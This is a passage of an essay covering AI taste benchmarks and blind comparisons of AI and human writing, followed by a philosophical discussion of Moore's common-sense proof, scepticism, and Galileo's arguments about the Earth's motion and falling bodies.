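The third flaw is that most of the pairs were too easy. Five AI models answered the questions with the order shuffled, so always choosing the first item could no longer help them. All five got all 170 book, brand and technical pairs right. Their scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%. The team sensibly treats the other three subjects as unmeasured instead of solved and says a second round needs harder pairs, but it has not yet fixed the flaw.

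The experts were nearly unanimous because the contrasts were obvious. Closer contrasts will divide them, and it will again be unclear whom to believe. TasteBench excludes pairs with less than 60% agreement, but when three experts choose between two options, at least two always agree, so the rule can't exclude anything unless an expert abstains. On the graphic-design verdicts described earlier, which are separate from TasteBench, the best scoring system matched the designers' majority only a little over half the time. So scores for judging design in the same year were near 90% on one set of pairs and near 50% on the other. The systems differed, but the choice of pairs probably accounts for much of the gap.

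### Models as designers

A model that recognises a good poster may not be able to make one. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model work out from award-winning designs what the designers' tasks might have been. This gave 403 briefs, of which 100 were for posters and 303 covered 20 categories of another award, including packaging, books and photography. Each brief gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One was for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that swimmers needed a ticket.

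Six image generators each made one picture per brief. The AI model that had written the briefs then scored every picture and every award winner separately, without knowing which was which. These are the average scores out of 100 for the posters, with the two best generators:

| Quality and its weight | Award winners | ArtArk | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic expression (20%) | 80.4 | 82.7 | 80.9 |
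| Creative originality (30%) | 77.2 | 71.4 | 63.6 |
| Visual organisation (15%) | 70.1 | 82.9 | 81.2 |
| Aesthetic expression (20%) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Formal completion (15%) | 80.4 | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| Overall | 78.3 | 79.6 | 75.8 |

ArtArk was the only generator to beat the award winners overall, by 1.4 points on posters and 0.4 points on the other designs. All six generators scored lower than the award winners on originality in both sets, although the judge thought all six organised their posters better.

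No designer scored any of this work. The human juries presumably found something in the winning posters that the AI judge missed or marked down. The judge's low score for the posters' organisation may reflect a preference for tidy layouts. The judge also saw only the first image from each award entry, which might be a detail or a single frame of a film. That probably hurt interactive and experiential work most, the categories where ArtArk had its largest leads, though each has only four briefs. The benchmark's code is in an online account called ArtArk-AI, so the people behind the test may have an interest in the winner.

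Even if the scores are right, the ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Chen and colleagues calculate that ArtArk would fall behind the award winners if originality counted for more than about 43% of the score on posters, or 36% on the other designs. Hume described two kinds of judge who would disagree about this, and thought neither was wrong. One is strict about faults, while the other "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke" ("pathetic" then meant moving).

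### When readers prefer the machine's prose

Nguyen says that Claude Opus 4.8 has yet to write a short story she enjoys more than Lydia Davis's. But she is only one reader, and she knew who had written each story. AI has done better in blind comparisons.

Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon reported the most useful of these comparisons in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They asked three language models and 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. Then 28 expert judges and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

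When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing under both conditions, though an earlier paper from the same project had described their judgments of the models without this training as mixed. In later interviews, expert writers said they became less confident in their own taste after learning that they had preferred the AI's prose.

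The earlier paper traced the experts' change of mind largely to stylistic quirks, such as the density of clichés, which the extra training removed. So the experts were reacting to something in the text, much as the kinsmen reacted to the leather. But the task was short imitation, where a model trained on everything an author published has an obvious advantage. Success at it is weak evidence that the model could plan a novel or develop a style of its own.

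In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people without special knowledge of poetry also rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They did slightly worse than chance at telling which poems were ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. If so, some readers were wrong about what they were reading, but others may have understood both kinds of poem and liked the simpler ones more.

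A preference model trained on readers' choices will learn from both groups. For LitBench (2025), Daniel Fein and colleagues collected pairs of stories from Reddit and used readers' votes to decide which story people preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes on 73% of 2,480 test pairs. Models trained on another 43,827 pairs agreed on 78%. Standard reward models averaged only about 53% on the trained annotators' verdicts described at the start.

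The two figures come from different stories and different models, so the gap doesn't prove that votes are easier to predict than considered verdicts. But Reddit normally shows popular replies first, as the second music experiment did with songs. A model trained on the votes may partly learn which stories got early votes, or what kind of opening attracts early readers.

### Error or difference

People disagree about design, art and prose partly because some of them are mistaken and partly because their tastes legitimately differ. Hume blamed some bad verdicts on prejudice or lack of practice, but he also thought a reader might reasonably love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out that Hume then has to decide which disagreements are blameless.

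He does offer a clue when he says that many people who would miss a fine stroke by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out. A researcher could test this on readers who prefer the more clichéd of two passages, by marking the clichés for some of them and asking them to choose again. Those who changed their minds had probably missed something, while those who kept their preference want something else from prose. The researcher would tell the other readers only that experts had preferred the other passage, then ask them to choose again too. If they switched just as often, the first group may also have been following the experts, as the listeners followed the download counts.

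When a developer averages readers' verdicts, unrelated mistakes have less effect on the result. But if the readers want different things, averaging may favour a passage that nobody minds and nobody would have chosen.

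## Moore's two hands: whether common sense is knowledge

Readers who disagree about a poem still agree that there is a page with words on it in front of them. Most people would see no need to include that belief in a survey or defend it, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people know such things or only assume them because they can't help it.

On 22 November 1939, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore told an audience at the British Academy that he could prove the existence of external things. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and said "and here is another". He concluded that since two hands existed, at least two external things existed. The lecture, *Proof of an External World* (Moore, 1939), was a reply to Immanuel Kant, who had called it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of things outside us "merely on faith".

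Moore explained carefully what he meant by "external." He cut a four-pointed star out of white paper, stared at it against a black background, then looked at a white sheet and saw a grey star there. The paper star was external because anyone in the room could have seen it and it could have existed with nobody looking. The grey star was not, because nobody else could have seen that very image. By the same test, hands and shadows are external, but a toothache isn't.

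Moore had listed similar beliefs in "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925). He wrote that he knew that he had a body, that it had once been much smaller, that it had never been far from the surface of the earth, and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. He called these truisms too obvious to be worth stating, but stated them because some philosophers held views that implied they were false or unknown.

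Moore said in the lecture that a proof must meet three conditions: the premise must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know the premise to be true, and the conclusion must follow from it. He thought his proof met all three. People accept similar proofs every day. If someone doubts that a page has three misprints, a friend can settle the matter by pointing them out one by one.

Moore admitted that he couldn't prove he had hands, since he would first have to prove that he wasn't dreaming. But he said he didn't need a proof, because people can know things they can't prove.

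### Running the argument backwards

PhilPapers' *Dogmatist and Moorean Replies to Skepticism* states the sceptic's argument much like this:

1. You don't know that you are not massively deceived, for example by a demon who gives you false experiences.
2. If you don't know that, you don't know that you have hands.
3. So you don't know that you have hands.

A Moorean accepts the link between the two kinds of knowledge and reasons in the other direction:

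1. You know that you have hands.
2. If you didn't know that you are not massively deceived, you wouldn't know that you have hands.
3. So you know that you are not massively deceived.

Both arguments are valid. The hands lecture concludes that external things exist, not that anyone knows they do, so it doesn't contain the second argument. Moore made the reversal in other papers, such as "Certainty", where he agreed that if he didn't know he was awake, he didn't know he was standing up. He said this "cuts both ways", so he could just as well argue that he knew he was standing up and therefore knew he was awake.

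To choose between the arguments, Moore compared how certain their premises are. Bertrand Russell had denied that anyone knows for certain that an object is a pencil or that another person is conscious. Moore found four assumptions behind this denial: that we don't know such things immediately, that they don't follow logically from anything we do know immediately, that our belief in them must therefore rest on analogy or induction, and that nothing resting on analogy or induction is certain. Moore accepted the first three and doubted the last. But he was more certain that he knew the object was a pencil than he was of any of the four assumptions, and Russell needed all of them. If each assumption independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 81%.

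The same comparison works on the sceptic's argument about hands. Let $H$ be the claim that you know you have hands, $D$ the claim that you don't know you are undeceived, and $L$ the link between them. They can't all be true, so a consistent person's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(H) + P(D) + P(L) \le 2$$

Someone who is 99.9% sure of $H$ and 99% sure of $L$ can give $D$ a probability of at most 1.1%. Someone who starts out 99% sure of both $D$ and $L$ can give $H$ at most 2%. Each of them has to doubt one of the three claims, but the arithmetic doesn't show who started with the right numbers. Moore saw this difficulty and asked "how on earth is it to be decided" which belief it is rational to be most certain of.

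In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan answers that the decision is easy in practice. J. M. E. McTaggart, an older Cambridge philosopher, had argued that time is unreal. If he was right, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. McTaggart's argument needed an abstract premise about what kind of property being past or future is, and Lycan says nobody could reasonably be surer of that premise than of having had breakfast first. Lycan thinks any deductive proof is only an invitation to compare the plausibility of its premises with that of denying its conclusion, because a reader who dislikes the conclusion can always reject a premise instead.

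Barry Stroud thought this missed the point. In his example, an apprentice detective investigating a murder in a country house works through the secretary's list of everyone who was there, rules out all but the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't answer, "You're wrong, because I know the butler did it." Stroud suspected that Moore was in the same position.

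But a Moorean can agree with the master, because it is more plausible that a secretary's list might leave someone out than that the apprentice knows who the murderer is. It is also clear how to check the list. Stroud instead needs a case where a general doubt defeats an ordinary belief as secure as "I have hands".

Moore was less convincing in explaining what was wrong with the argument from dreaming. He pointed out that philosophers who rely on the fact that people dream are claiming to know that fact, which they couldn't do if they might be dreaming now. A sceptic can reply that she is only drawing out the consequences of what Moore believes. Moore then granted that if he could have all his present experiences and memories in a dream, he couldn't know that he was awake. He thought that having them all while dreaming was probably self-contradictory, but he gave no argument, and most philosophers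 since have thought it possible. He would have done better to rest his case on the comparison.

### Reid and the two faculties

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, had defended common sense against David Hume more than 150 years earlier. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), a sceptic urges him to stop believing his senses until he can justify that belief by reason. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, when "they came both out of the same shop". He argues that a maker who gave him one faulty faculty could have given him another.

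The maker Reid had in mind was God, but the argument doesn't depend on religion. Anyone who checks their eyesight has to use sight, touch or memory, and anyone who checks their reasoning has to reason, so neither perception nor reasoning can be tested without taking something for granted. People also make mistakes in reasoning, for example when they add up a long column of figures.

One workshop can make good clocks and bad barometers, so a sceptic might say that reason is reliable and the senses are not. But she would need evidence that the senses are the faulty ones, and she would have to use her senses to get it. She could also distrust both faculties. Reid conceded that no argument would then change her mind, though she would have no argument to offer either. His point therefore works against a philosopher who uses reason to discredit the senses and never asks why reason should be exempt,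 but it doesn't prove that either faculty is reliable.

Reid used the term "first principles" for the beliefs that other knowledge depends on, and in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) he described how to recognise one. People of all ages and nations accept it, whether or not they are educated. It appears in children too early to have come from teaching or reasoning. Nobody can manage everyday life without it, and denying it seems both false and absurd. A philosopher who rejects one first principle will usually turn out to accept another that has equally good grounds.

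Most of the 4,407 claims in the survey would fail these marks, but the marks still don't guarantee truth. For most of history, the belief that the ground is at rest would have passed nearly all of them. Reid could say that the senses reveal only that the ground isn't moving relative to us, and that people wrongly inferred that it was at rest. That may be right, but nobody drew the distinction until astronomers gave them a reason to.

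### Circular proofs

Most philosophers who have written about the two hands think Moore begged the question, and many have assumed he didn't notice. Doulas, in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, uses Moore's unpublished lecture notes to show that he had worried about circular proofs for a decade. In lectures of 1928–29 and 1938–39, Moore distinguished an argument whose conclusion repeats a premise from one whose premise nobody could know without already knowing the conclusion. He thought only the second kind mattered, but the three conditions for a proof that he gave the British Academy rule out only the first.

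Doulas traces the omission to a puzzle in the later notes. Moore thought it was circular to argue that God exists because God inspired the Bible, since you can't know that God inspired anything without knowing that God exists. But it seems fine to argue that the logician J. N. Keynes was alive in 1884 because he wrote a preface that year, even though you can't know that he wrote it without knowing that he was alive. Moore told his students that he couldn't find the difference between the two arguments. Doulas's suggestion that he dropped the condition for this reason is partly guesswork, but it fits the dates.

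Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, gives the best-known account of what is wrong with Moore's proof. Suppose Jones has just eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. That is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that he will die soon. The evidence for the dose is also evidence for the death, so Wright says that the argument *transmits* it.

Suppose that Jones has marked an X on a ballot paper. That is normally evidence that he has voted, and if he has voted, an election is taking place. But in a country that holds practice elections as often as real ones, the X is no evidence that he has voted unless you have some other reason to think that the election is real. Anyone there with good reason to believe that Jones voted therefore already has good reason to believe that an election is taking place, and inferring it from his vote adds no support.

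Wright thinks Moore's proof resembles the election. Moore seems to see a hand in front of him, but whether that experience is evidence of a hand depends on background information. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) illustrates this with a sleeper who wakes to a bright light outside the window. The light might be the moon or a car headlight, and which one it is evidence for may depend on what the sleeper knows about the lunar cycle. Wright thinks Moore's experience is evidence of a hand only if Moore already has reason to believe in a material world, so his hands can't provide that reason.

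This may also solve Moore's puzzle about Keynes. A printed preface dated 1884 is evidence that Keynes wrote it and that he was alive, even for a reader with no earlier opinion about either. But the Bible is evidence that God inspired it only for a reader who already believes in God.

Wright then shows how a sceptic could use the diagnosis:

1. Only the evidence of the senses can justify particular beliefs about the material world.
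2. That evidence counts only if we have independent reason to believe that there is a material world.
3. So the evidence of the senses can't justify the belief that there is one.
4. Nothing else can justify it.
5. The belief could be false, so it needs justification.

It follows that everything we believe about our surroundings depends on an unsupported assumption. Elections don't have this problem, because we can ask an official whether the vote is real. The same pattern of argument threatens our beliefs about other minds and the past.

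According to *Facts and certainty* (2018), Russell was willing to stop calling our beliefs "knowledge" as long as he could still call them reasonable. That is a sensible reply to a sceptic who only points out that we might be wrong, but it doesn't help here, because if the five steps are correct, belief in a material world isn't even reasonable.

### Seeing is enough, or is it?

James Pryor rejects the claim that the senses need independent support. He calls his view dogmatism. If it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, that alone gives you some justification for believing there is one. You need evidence against a deceiving demon only once you have some reason to suspect one. Pryor's position is more modest than Moore's, because he concedes in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000) that perception never gives conclusive knowledge and that all our experiences could be false.

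Pryor defended Moore's proof in *What's wrong with Moore's argument?* (2004). He argued that Moore can gain justification for believing in an external world by reasoning as he did, but that the proof can't persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* explains that, on Pryor's account, the sceptic's doubts make it irrational for her to rely on her experience, even if that experience justifies the belief. Similarly, a man who wrongly thinks his thermometer is broken has good evidence in its reading, but he can't sensibly act on it until someone convinces him that the thermometer works.

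Justifying and persuading are different things, and critics of Moore often run them together. But there is a serious difficulty with the idea that looking at a hand counts against a deception, which Roger White pressed in 2006. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that someone is feeding you the experience of a hand when there is no hand, and let $E$ be that experience. Since $F$ predicts $E$ with certainty,

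$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(F)}{P(E)} \ge P(F)$$

If you gave $F$ one chance in a thousand beforehand, and thought you had an even chance of having the experience, you should give $F$ two chances in a thousand afterward, so seeing the hand has made this particular deception more likely. Some dogmatists reply that ordinary probabilities are a bad model of someone who hasn't yet formed any opinion about demons. They may be right, but the calculation suggests that if we are justified in dismissing $F$, we were justified before we looked.

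The dogmatist also may not need the proof. Moretti, in *The dogmatist, Moore's proof and transmission failure*, argues that even if dogmatism is true, the proof fails to transmit justification in one of the senses Wright defined. He adds that this failure doesn't weaken dogmatism as a reply to the sceptic. An experience of a hand may justify belief in a material world directly, without Moore's proof.

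### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the last of Wright's five steps, the demand for justification. He spent much of the last eighteen months of his life on Moore's examples, and his editors published the notes as *On Certainty* in 1969. He thought Moore was right that nobody can seriously doubt having hands, but wrong to say "I know" about it. People say they know something when they can explain how, or when somebody might have doubted it. Wittgenstein observed that in normal circumstances, my having two hands is as certain as any evidence I could offer for it, so looking at my hands to check could just as well be a test of my eyes.

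He compared such beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. A chemist testing a sample may doubt the label, the reagent or her own notes, but she doesn't doubt that the bottle still exists when she turns away from it. If she did, no result could count for or against anything. People can therefore doubt some things only if they leave many others undoubted.

This describes well how inquiry works, but it may not answer the sceptic, who can agree that chemists must assume that bottles persist and still ask whether they do. A necessary assumption can be false, as when an accountant has to assume that the receipts are genuine and some are not.

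One of Wittgenstein's examples illustrates the danger. He wrote that everybody believed it was impossible to get to the moon, and that people who thought otherwise would not know much that we know. His notes were published in the year that astronauts first walked there. Wittgenstein had allowed for such changes, comparing our certainties to a riverbed, parts of which shift over time while others are hard rock. But in 1950, the impossibility of reaching the moon felt as firm as rock to him. So when a community treats a belief as beyond question, its members can't tell from that whether they will have to give it up.

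A Moorean could give up the word "know" and keep almost all of the argument. Even if I don't know that I have hands, I can still use the claim as a premise, and the comparison of certainty works much as before.

### Russell's argument from physics

Russell thought the trouble with common sense came from science rather than from demons. In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), he argued that naive realism, the view that things are just as they appear, leads to physics, and that physics shows naive realism to be false. Set out in full, the argument is:

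1. If naive realism is true, physics is true.
2. If physics is true, naive realism is false.
3. So if naive realism is true, it is false.
4. So it is false.

The logic is valid, since no true statement can imply its own falsehood. But the opening premise is too strong, because trusting one's eyes doesn't logically imply quantum theory. Physicists began by trusting what they saw, but they also needed instruments, mathematics and many guesses.

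Russell could weaken the premise and say that our evidence for physics comes from observation, while physics shows that observation misleads us. This is puzzling but not contradictory. Explorers can use a map to find out that it is wrong about a river, if it is right about enough else. But if physics showed that no physicist had ever seen a dial or a photographic plate, we would lose our evidence for physics.

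Russell's argument gives us good reason to give up a common-sense theory of what a hand is like, but not to doubt that hands exist. Physics does count against the belief that grass has the greenness we experience whether or not anybody is looking. But Lycan points out that a granite boulder turns out to be almost entirely empty space, and nobody concludes that there are no boulders. Moore had allowed for this in 1925, when he said he was certain that truisms such as "the earth has existed for many years" are true but quite uncertain how to analyse them.

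### Why science should be allowed to win

Lycan says that science can overturn common sense, but metaphysics "can only throw spitballs". Thomas Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* (2008) attributes this difference to scientists' ability to make surprising predictions, which is a better reason than philosophy's lower standing.

Suppose you give a strange theory one chance in 10,000. It predicts an observation that you would otherwise expect only once in a million times. If the observation occurs, the theory's probability rises to

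$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.99$$

Even people with no sympathy for the theory could see the result. Kelly points out that philosophers who deny that chairs exist can't offer a result like that. Even if every chair disappeared tomorrow, that wouldn't support their theory. They can only give us arguments, and how we should respond to an argument depends partly on how sure we are that its conclusion is false.

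Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies with an example from physics. Most people assume that if a piano recital and a baseball game happened at the same time, that is simply a fact. According to special relativity, it is true in some frames of reference and false in others. A rival theory, which Rinard calls neo-Lorentzian, holds that one frame has the real simultaneity. The two theories make exactly the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and the principle that we should prefer simpler theories is philosophical. The argument for relativity is only as strong as its weakest premise, so anyone who gives up absolute simultaneity for relativity is trusting that principle over common sense.

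This refutes the claim that no philosophical premise can outweigh a common-sense belief, but it doesn't show that one can outweigh "I have hands". Rinard acknowledges that someone might say absolute simultaneity was never as certain as that. People rarely think about it, and nothing in daily life depends on it because everyday speeds are far below that of light.

The preference for simplicity may even help Moore. Russell used it in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where he sees a cat first in one corner of the room and later in another. If the cat exists only while he sees it, it is odd that it should get hungry in between. The simplest explanation is that the cat also exists when he doesn't see it. Rinard thinks that one of the sceptic's premises, that appearances favour neither a real hand nor an illusion of one, is at least as compelling as the preference for simplicity. But if simplicity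 can decide between two theories that predict the same observations, it can also count against the demon hypothesis, because the demon would have to imitate the way real things behave.

### Morality and free will

A Moorean argument protects a common-sense belief only if that belief is more certain than the premises brought against it, so it can't protect common sense as a whole. Kelly grants that much of what "everyone knows" changes from one age to another, and gives old beliefs about the intelligence of different races as an example. But he thinks a "Hard Core" doesn't change, including the belief that many people have lived on the earth.

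Some moral beliefs look nearly as firm. In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective moral values, partly because they would have to be unlike anything else in the universe. A Moorean can reply that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and that we are surer of this than of any principle about what kinds of things the universe can contain. The claim about how sure we are seems right.

But strong moral convictions have been wrong more often than strong convictions about hands. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and many of his free contemporaries would have thought it obvious. Our moral beliefs may also have an explanation that doesn't require them to be true. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection would have favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and raise children, such as that we owe more to our own family than to strangers. Selection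 favours true beliefs about cliffs because false ones can be fatal, but it is harder to see why it would favour true moral beliefs. A Moorean can still defend the judgement about torture, on which people hardly disagree, but has a much weaker case for a belief whose main support is that one society finds it natural.

It is hard even to say what common sense holds about free will. Reid took it as a first principle that we have some power over our actions. Opponents argue that if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything we do, our choices follow from things that happened before we were born, and we have no control over those. A Moorean might answer, "I know I could have had tea instead of coffee."

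In 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described to participants a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86% said no. Other participants read about a man in that universe who killed his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully responsible. Someone who wants to defend the common-sense view has to choose between these answers, and the strength of people's convictions doesn't settle which to choose, because people had convictions both ways. We can defend the belief that I chose coffee by comparing how strongly we hold our convictions, but that comparison doesn't show what choosing requires.

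### Churchland against beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland attacked common sense more radically in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs, desires and fears. For example, they might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Churchland argued that this way of explaining people is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology, and that it is probably false. He thought there may be no beliefs or desires, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning objects gave off.

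He offered three kinds of evidence. Folk psychology is almost no help in explaining sleep, memory, mental illness or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. And it doesn't fit with what scientists have learned about the brain, whereas chemistry and biology fit together well.

A popular objection to Churchland is that he refutes himself, since he must believe that there are no beliefs. He replied with a parody in which someone who thinks that living things need a vital spirit argues that anyone who denies this must lack vital spirit, and is therefore dead and not worth listening to. The parody works because Churchland's critics can't simply assume that making an assertion requires having a belief. If he is right, another account of assertion will replace the one in terms of belief.

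Terence Horgan and James Woodward gave a better reply in "Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay" (1985). They said it is unfair to blame a theory for failing to explain things it was never about. Nobody faults economics for having no account of sleep. They also denied that folk psychology had made no progress, since psychologists who work with beliefs and desires have learned a good deal, including how people misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. They added that a good theory doesn't have to match the brain's parts one to one.

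Folk psychology also makes remarkable predictions. Jerry Fodor gave the example of a stranger who phones him from another state and invites him to give a lecture. Fodor says he will arrive on a certain flight, and when the stranger goes to the airport, Fodor is there. No neuroscientist could have predicted that from the state of Fodor's brain. But such predictions don't prove that folk psychology is true, because astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth also predicted eclipses.

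Lycan has also used the Moorean comparison against Churchland, arguing that it is more certain that people sometimes want a drink than that any argument against wants is sound. But Lycan allows science to correct common sense, and Churchland's complaints are about how well a theory explains and predicts, which is the kind of complaint scientists make, rather than a metaphysical principle. If neuroscientists had a theory that predicted behavior better than talk of beliefs and desires does, the comparison might well favor Churchland, but more than forty years after he made his complaints, they don't have one.

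A theory like that might show that the brain contains no separate state for each thing a person believes or wants. Many philosophers who defend folk psychology think it does, and they would have to change their minds. But Moore's distinction between a truth and its analysis suggests that it would take far more to show that nobody has ever wanted a drink.

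## Everyday beliefs about motion and the Earth

If Moore had been writing in 1500, his list of truisms might well have included the belief that the Earth stands still. Nearly everyone took this for granted, and they would have been surer of it than of any premise in an astronomer's argument against it. People also believed that heavy things fall faster than light ones, which anyone can confirm by dropping a stone and a leaf. Everyday experience gave good evidence for both beliefs, and people had relied on them for thousands of years without harm.

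### The stone and the tower

Defenders of a motionless Earth had an argument as well as the feeling that the ground is still. They argued that if the Earth turned once a day, a tower would move east while a stone dropped from its top was falling, so the stone would land to the west. At the latitude of Pisa, the ground would be moving at about 335 metres a second. A stone takes just over three seconds to fall 50 metres, so by this reasoning it should land about a kilometre behind the tower, but it actually lands at the foot.

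Galileo stated the argument at full strength in *Dialogue on the Two Great World Systems* (Galilei, 1953 edition), first published in 1632. Its speakers include Salviati, who argues Galileo's case for a moving Earth, and Simplicio, who defends Aristotle. Salviati adds an example from gunnery. Suppose a cannonball has a range of five miles and the Earth moves three miles east during its flight. A ball fired west should land eight miles from the cannon, and a ball fired east only two miles away, yet gunners find that the ranges are equal. Simplicio is delighted and thinks nobody can answer this.

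Salviati asks how Simplicio knows that the stone falls straight down. Simplicio says he can see it slide along the wall. But if the tower is moving and the stone still slides along the wall, it must be moving sideways too, and its path is slanted. People see only that the stone stays beside the tower, so they can't conclude that it falls straight down unless they already know the tower is still, which is what they were trying to prove.

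The third speaker, Sagredo, suggests a better version of the argument: a stone dropped from a moving tower couldn't stay beside it, so the tower must be still. This isn't circular, but it depends on the hidden assumption that the stone stops sharing the tower's motion when someone lets go. Simplicio accepts the assumption because he mistakenly thinks a stone can't naturally move down and around at the same time. The stone is already moving east with the tower before anyone drops it, and it keeps that motion as it falls because nothing takes it away.

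Simplicio cites ships as evidence, saying that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands behind the mast. On a ship sailing at 5 metres a second, a stone that falls for two seconds would land 10 metres back, far enough for any sailor to notice. But Simplicio has never tried it. He trusts the authors who report it, and Salviati suspects that they trusted earlier authors and that none of them had tried it either. If so, all their books were no better evidence than one. Salviati hasn't tried it either, yet he is just as sure of the opposite result, and he is right. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had the experiment done on a galley in 1640, and the stone landed at the foot of the mast.

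*Galileo's Dialogue* also describes an experiment that any ship's passenger could do. The passenger stays in a closed cabin below decks with some flies and a bottle that drips into a narrow-necked bottle beneath it. While the ship is at anchor, the flies go equally fast in every direction and the drops fall into the lower bottle. The same happens when the ship moves steadily, at any speed. Rest and steady motion feel the same, so the feeling that the ground is still is not evidence that it is.

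This answers an objection to the Earth's motion but doesn't prove that the Earth moves, as Simplicio points out at the end of that day's discussion. Galileo's positive arguments vary in quality. Sagredo says that turning the whole sky to keep the Earth at rest would be like climbing the dome of Florence's cathedral and expecting the countryside to revolve so that you needn't turn your head. That is a reasonable appeal to simplicity. But in *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, another translation of the book, Salviati also appeals to common sense. He argues that the Earth probably moves because, like the moving planets, it gives off no light, while the Sun and stars shine and so probably stand still. He was right about the Earth, but the Sun and stars also move, and whether a body gives off light doesn't determine whether it moves.

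Galileo wasn't quite right about the stone either. He thought it had a natural tendency to circle with the Earth. According to Newton's later theory, the stone keeps the eastward speed it had at the top of the tower, which is slightly greater than the ground's because the top is farther from the Earth's axis. In a 50-metre fall, it should therefore land about half a centimetre east of the point directly below. Nobody in 1632 could have noticed such a small shift, and it is in the opposite direction to the one Aristotle's followers expected.

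Stones dropped from towers do land at the foot, and physicists corrected only what people had inferred from this. Russell's fear that physics would discredit the evidence it started from did not come true in this case.

### Two stones tied together

Aristotle turned the belief about falling into an exact rule. He held that a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. Galileo answered him in *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage that Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Galileo imagines a large stone that falls at a speed of 8 tied to a small one that falls at a speed of 4. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at more than 8 (at 12, by Aristotle's exact rule), which is a contradiction.

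Simplicio can't see how adding weight could not add speed. Salviati answers that a load presses on your shoulders only while you are holding it up. If you fell as fast as the load, it couldn't press on you, just as you can't spear a man who is running away as fast as you are chasing him. The small stone therefore doesn't push the large one down while both are falling. People may have misjudged how things fall because they relied on how heavy things feel in the hand.

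Galileo needed no instruments for this argument and hardly any mathematics. He refuted an everyday belief about weight using ordinary reasoning and another everyday idea, that a slow thing drags on a fast one. These two parts of common sense conflicted, and nobody seems to have shown it so clearly before. So someone who rejects the belief about weight isn't necessarily setting science against common sense.

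However, the argument proves less than Galileo wanted. He concluded that stones of the same material all fall at the same speed, but the contradiction arises only if speed depends on weight alone. Large hailstones fall faster than small ones, and a large one tied to a small one with a thread would fall at a speed in between, although the pair is heavier than either. This is not a contradiction, because the pair has a different shape from a single hailstone of the same weight. The blog post *Everybody must have stones* (2015) also calls the argument "not entirely correct" for a tall enough drop. The argument refutes Aristotle's rule, but it takes an experiment to show that stones in a vacuum fall together.

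Palmieri (2005) notes that it is unclear whether Galileo ever dropped anything from the tower at Pisa. In Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, Salviati says that when a hundred-pound iron ball and a one-pound ball fall 100 cubits, the large one lands two finger-breadths ahead. He tells Simplicio not to use this small gap to excuse Aristotle's error of 99 cubits. That is fair, but Galileo's gap looks too small. With modern values for air resistance, the small ball should be well over half a metre behind.

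### What air leaves true

The downward acceleration of a falling object is

$$a = g - \frac{D}{m}$$

where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared, $D$ is the drag of the air and $m$ is the object's mass. Gravity pulls ten times as hard on ten times the mass, but that mass is also ten times as hard to accelerate, so $g$ is the same for everything. Drag depends on an object's size, shape and speed. A lead ball and a wooden ball of the same size meet the same drag at the same speed, but it slows the lead ball less because $m$ is larger. The lead ball lands first, as most people would expect.

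In a long fall, drag grows until it balances the weight, and the object stops speeding up. For balls of the same size, this final speed rises roughly with the square root of the weight, so a ball ten times as heavy falls about 3.2 times as fast. For small balls sinking slowly through honey, drag is proportional to speed, so Aristotle's rule is almost exactly right if "weight" means the ball's weight minus the liquid's upward push.

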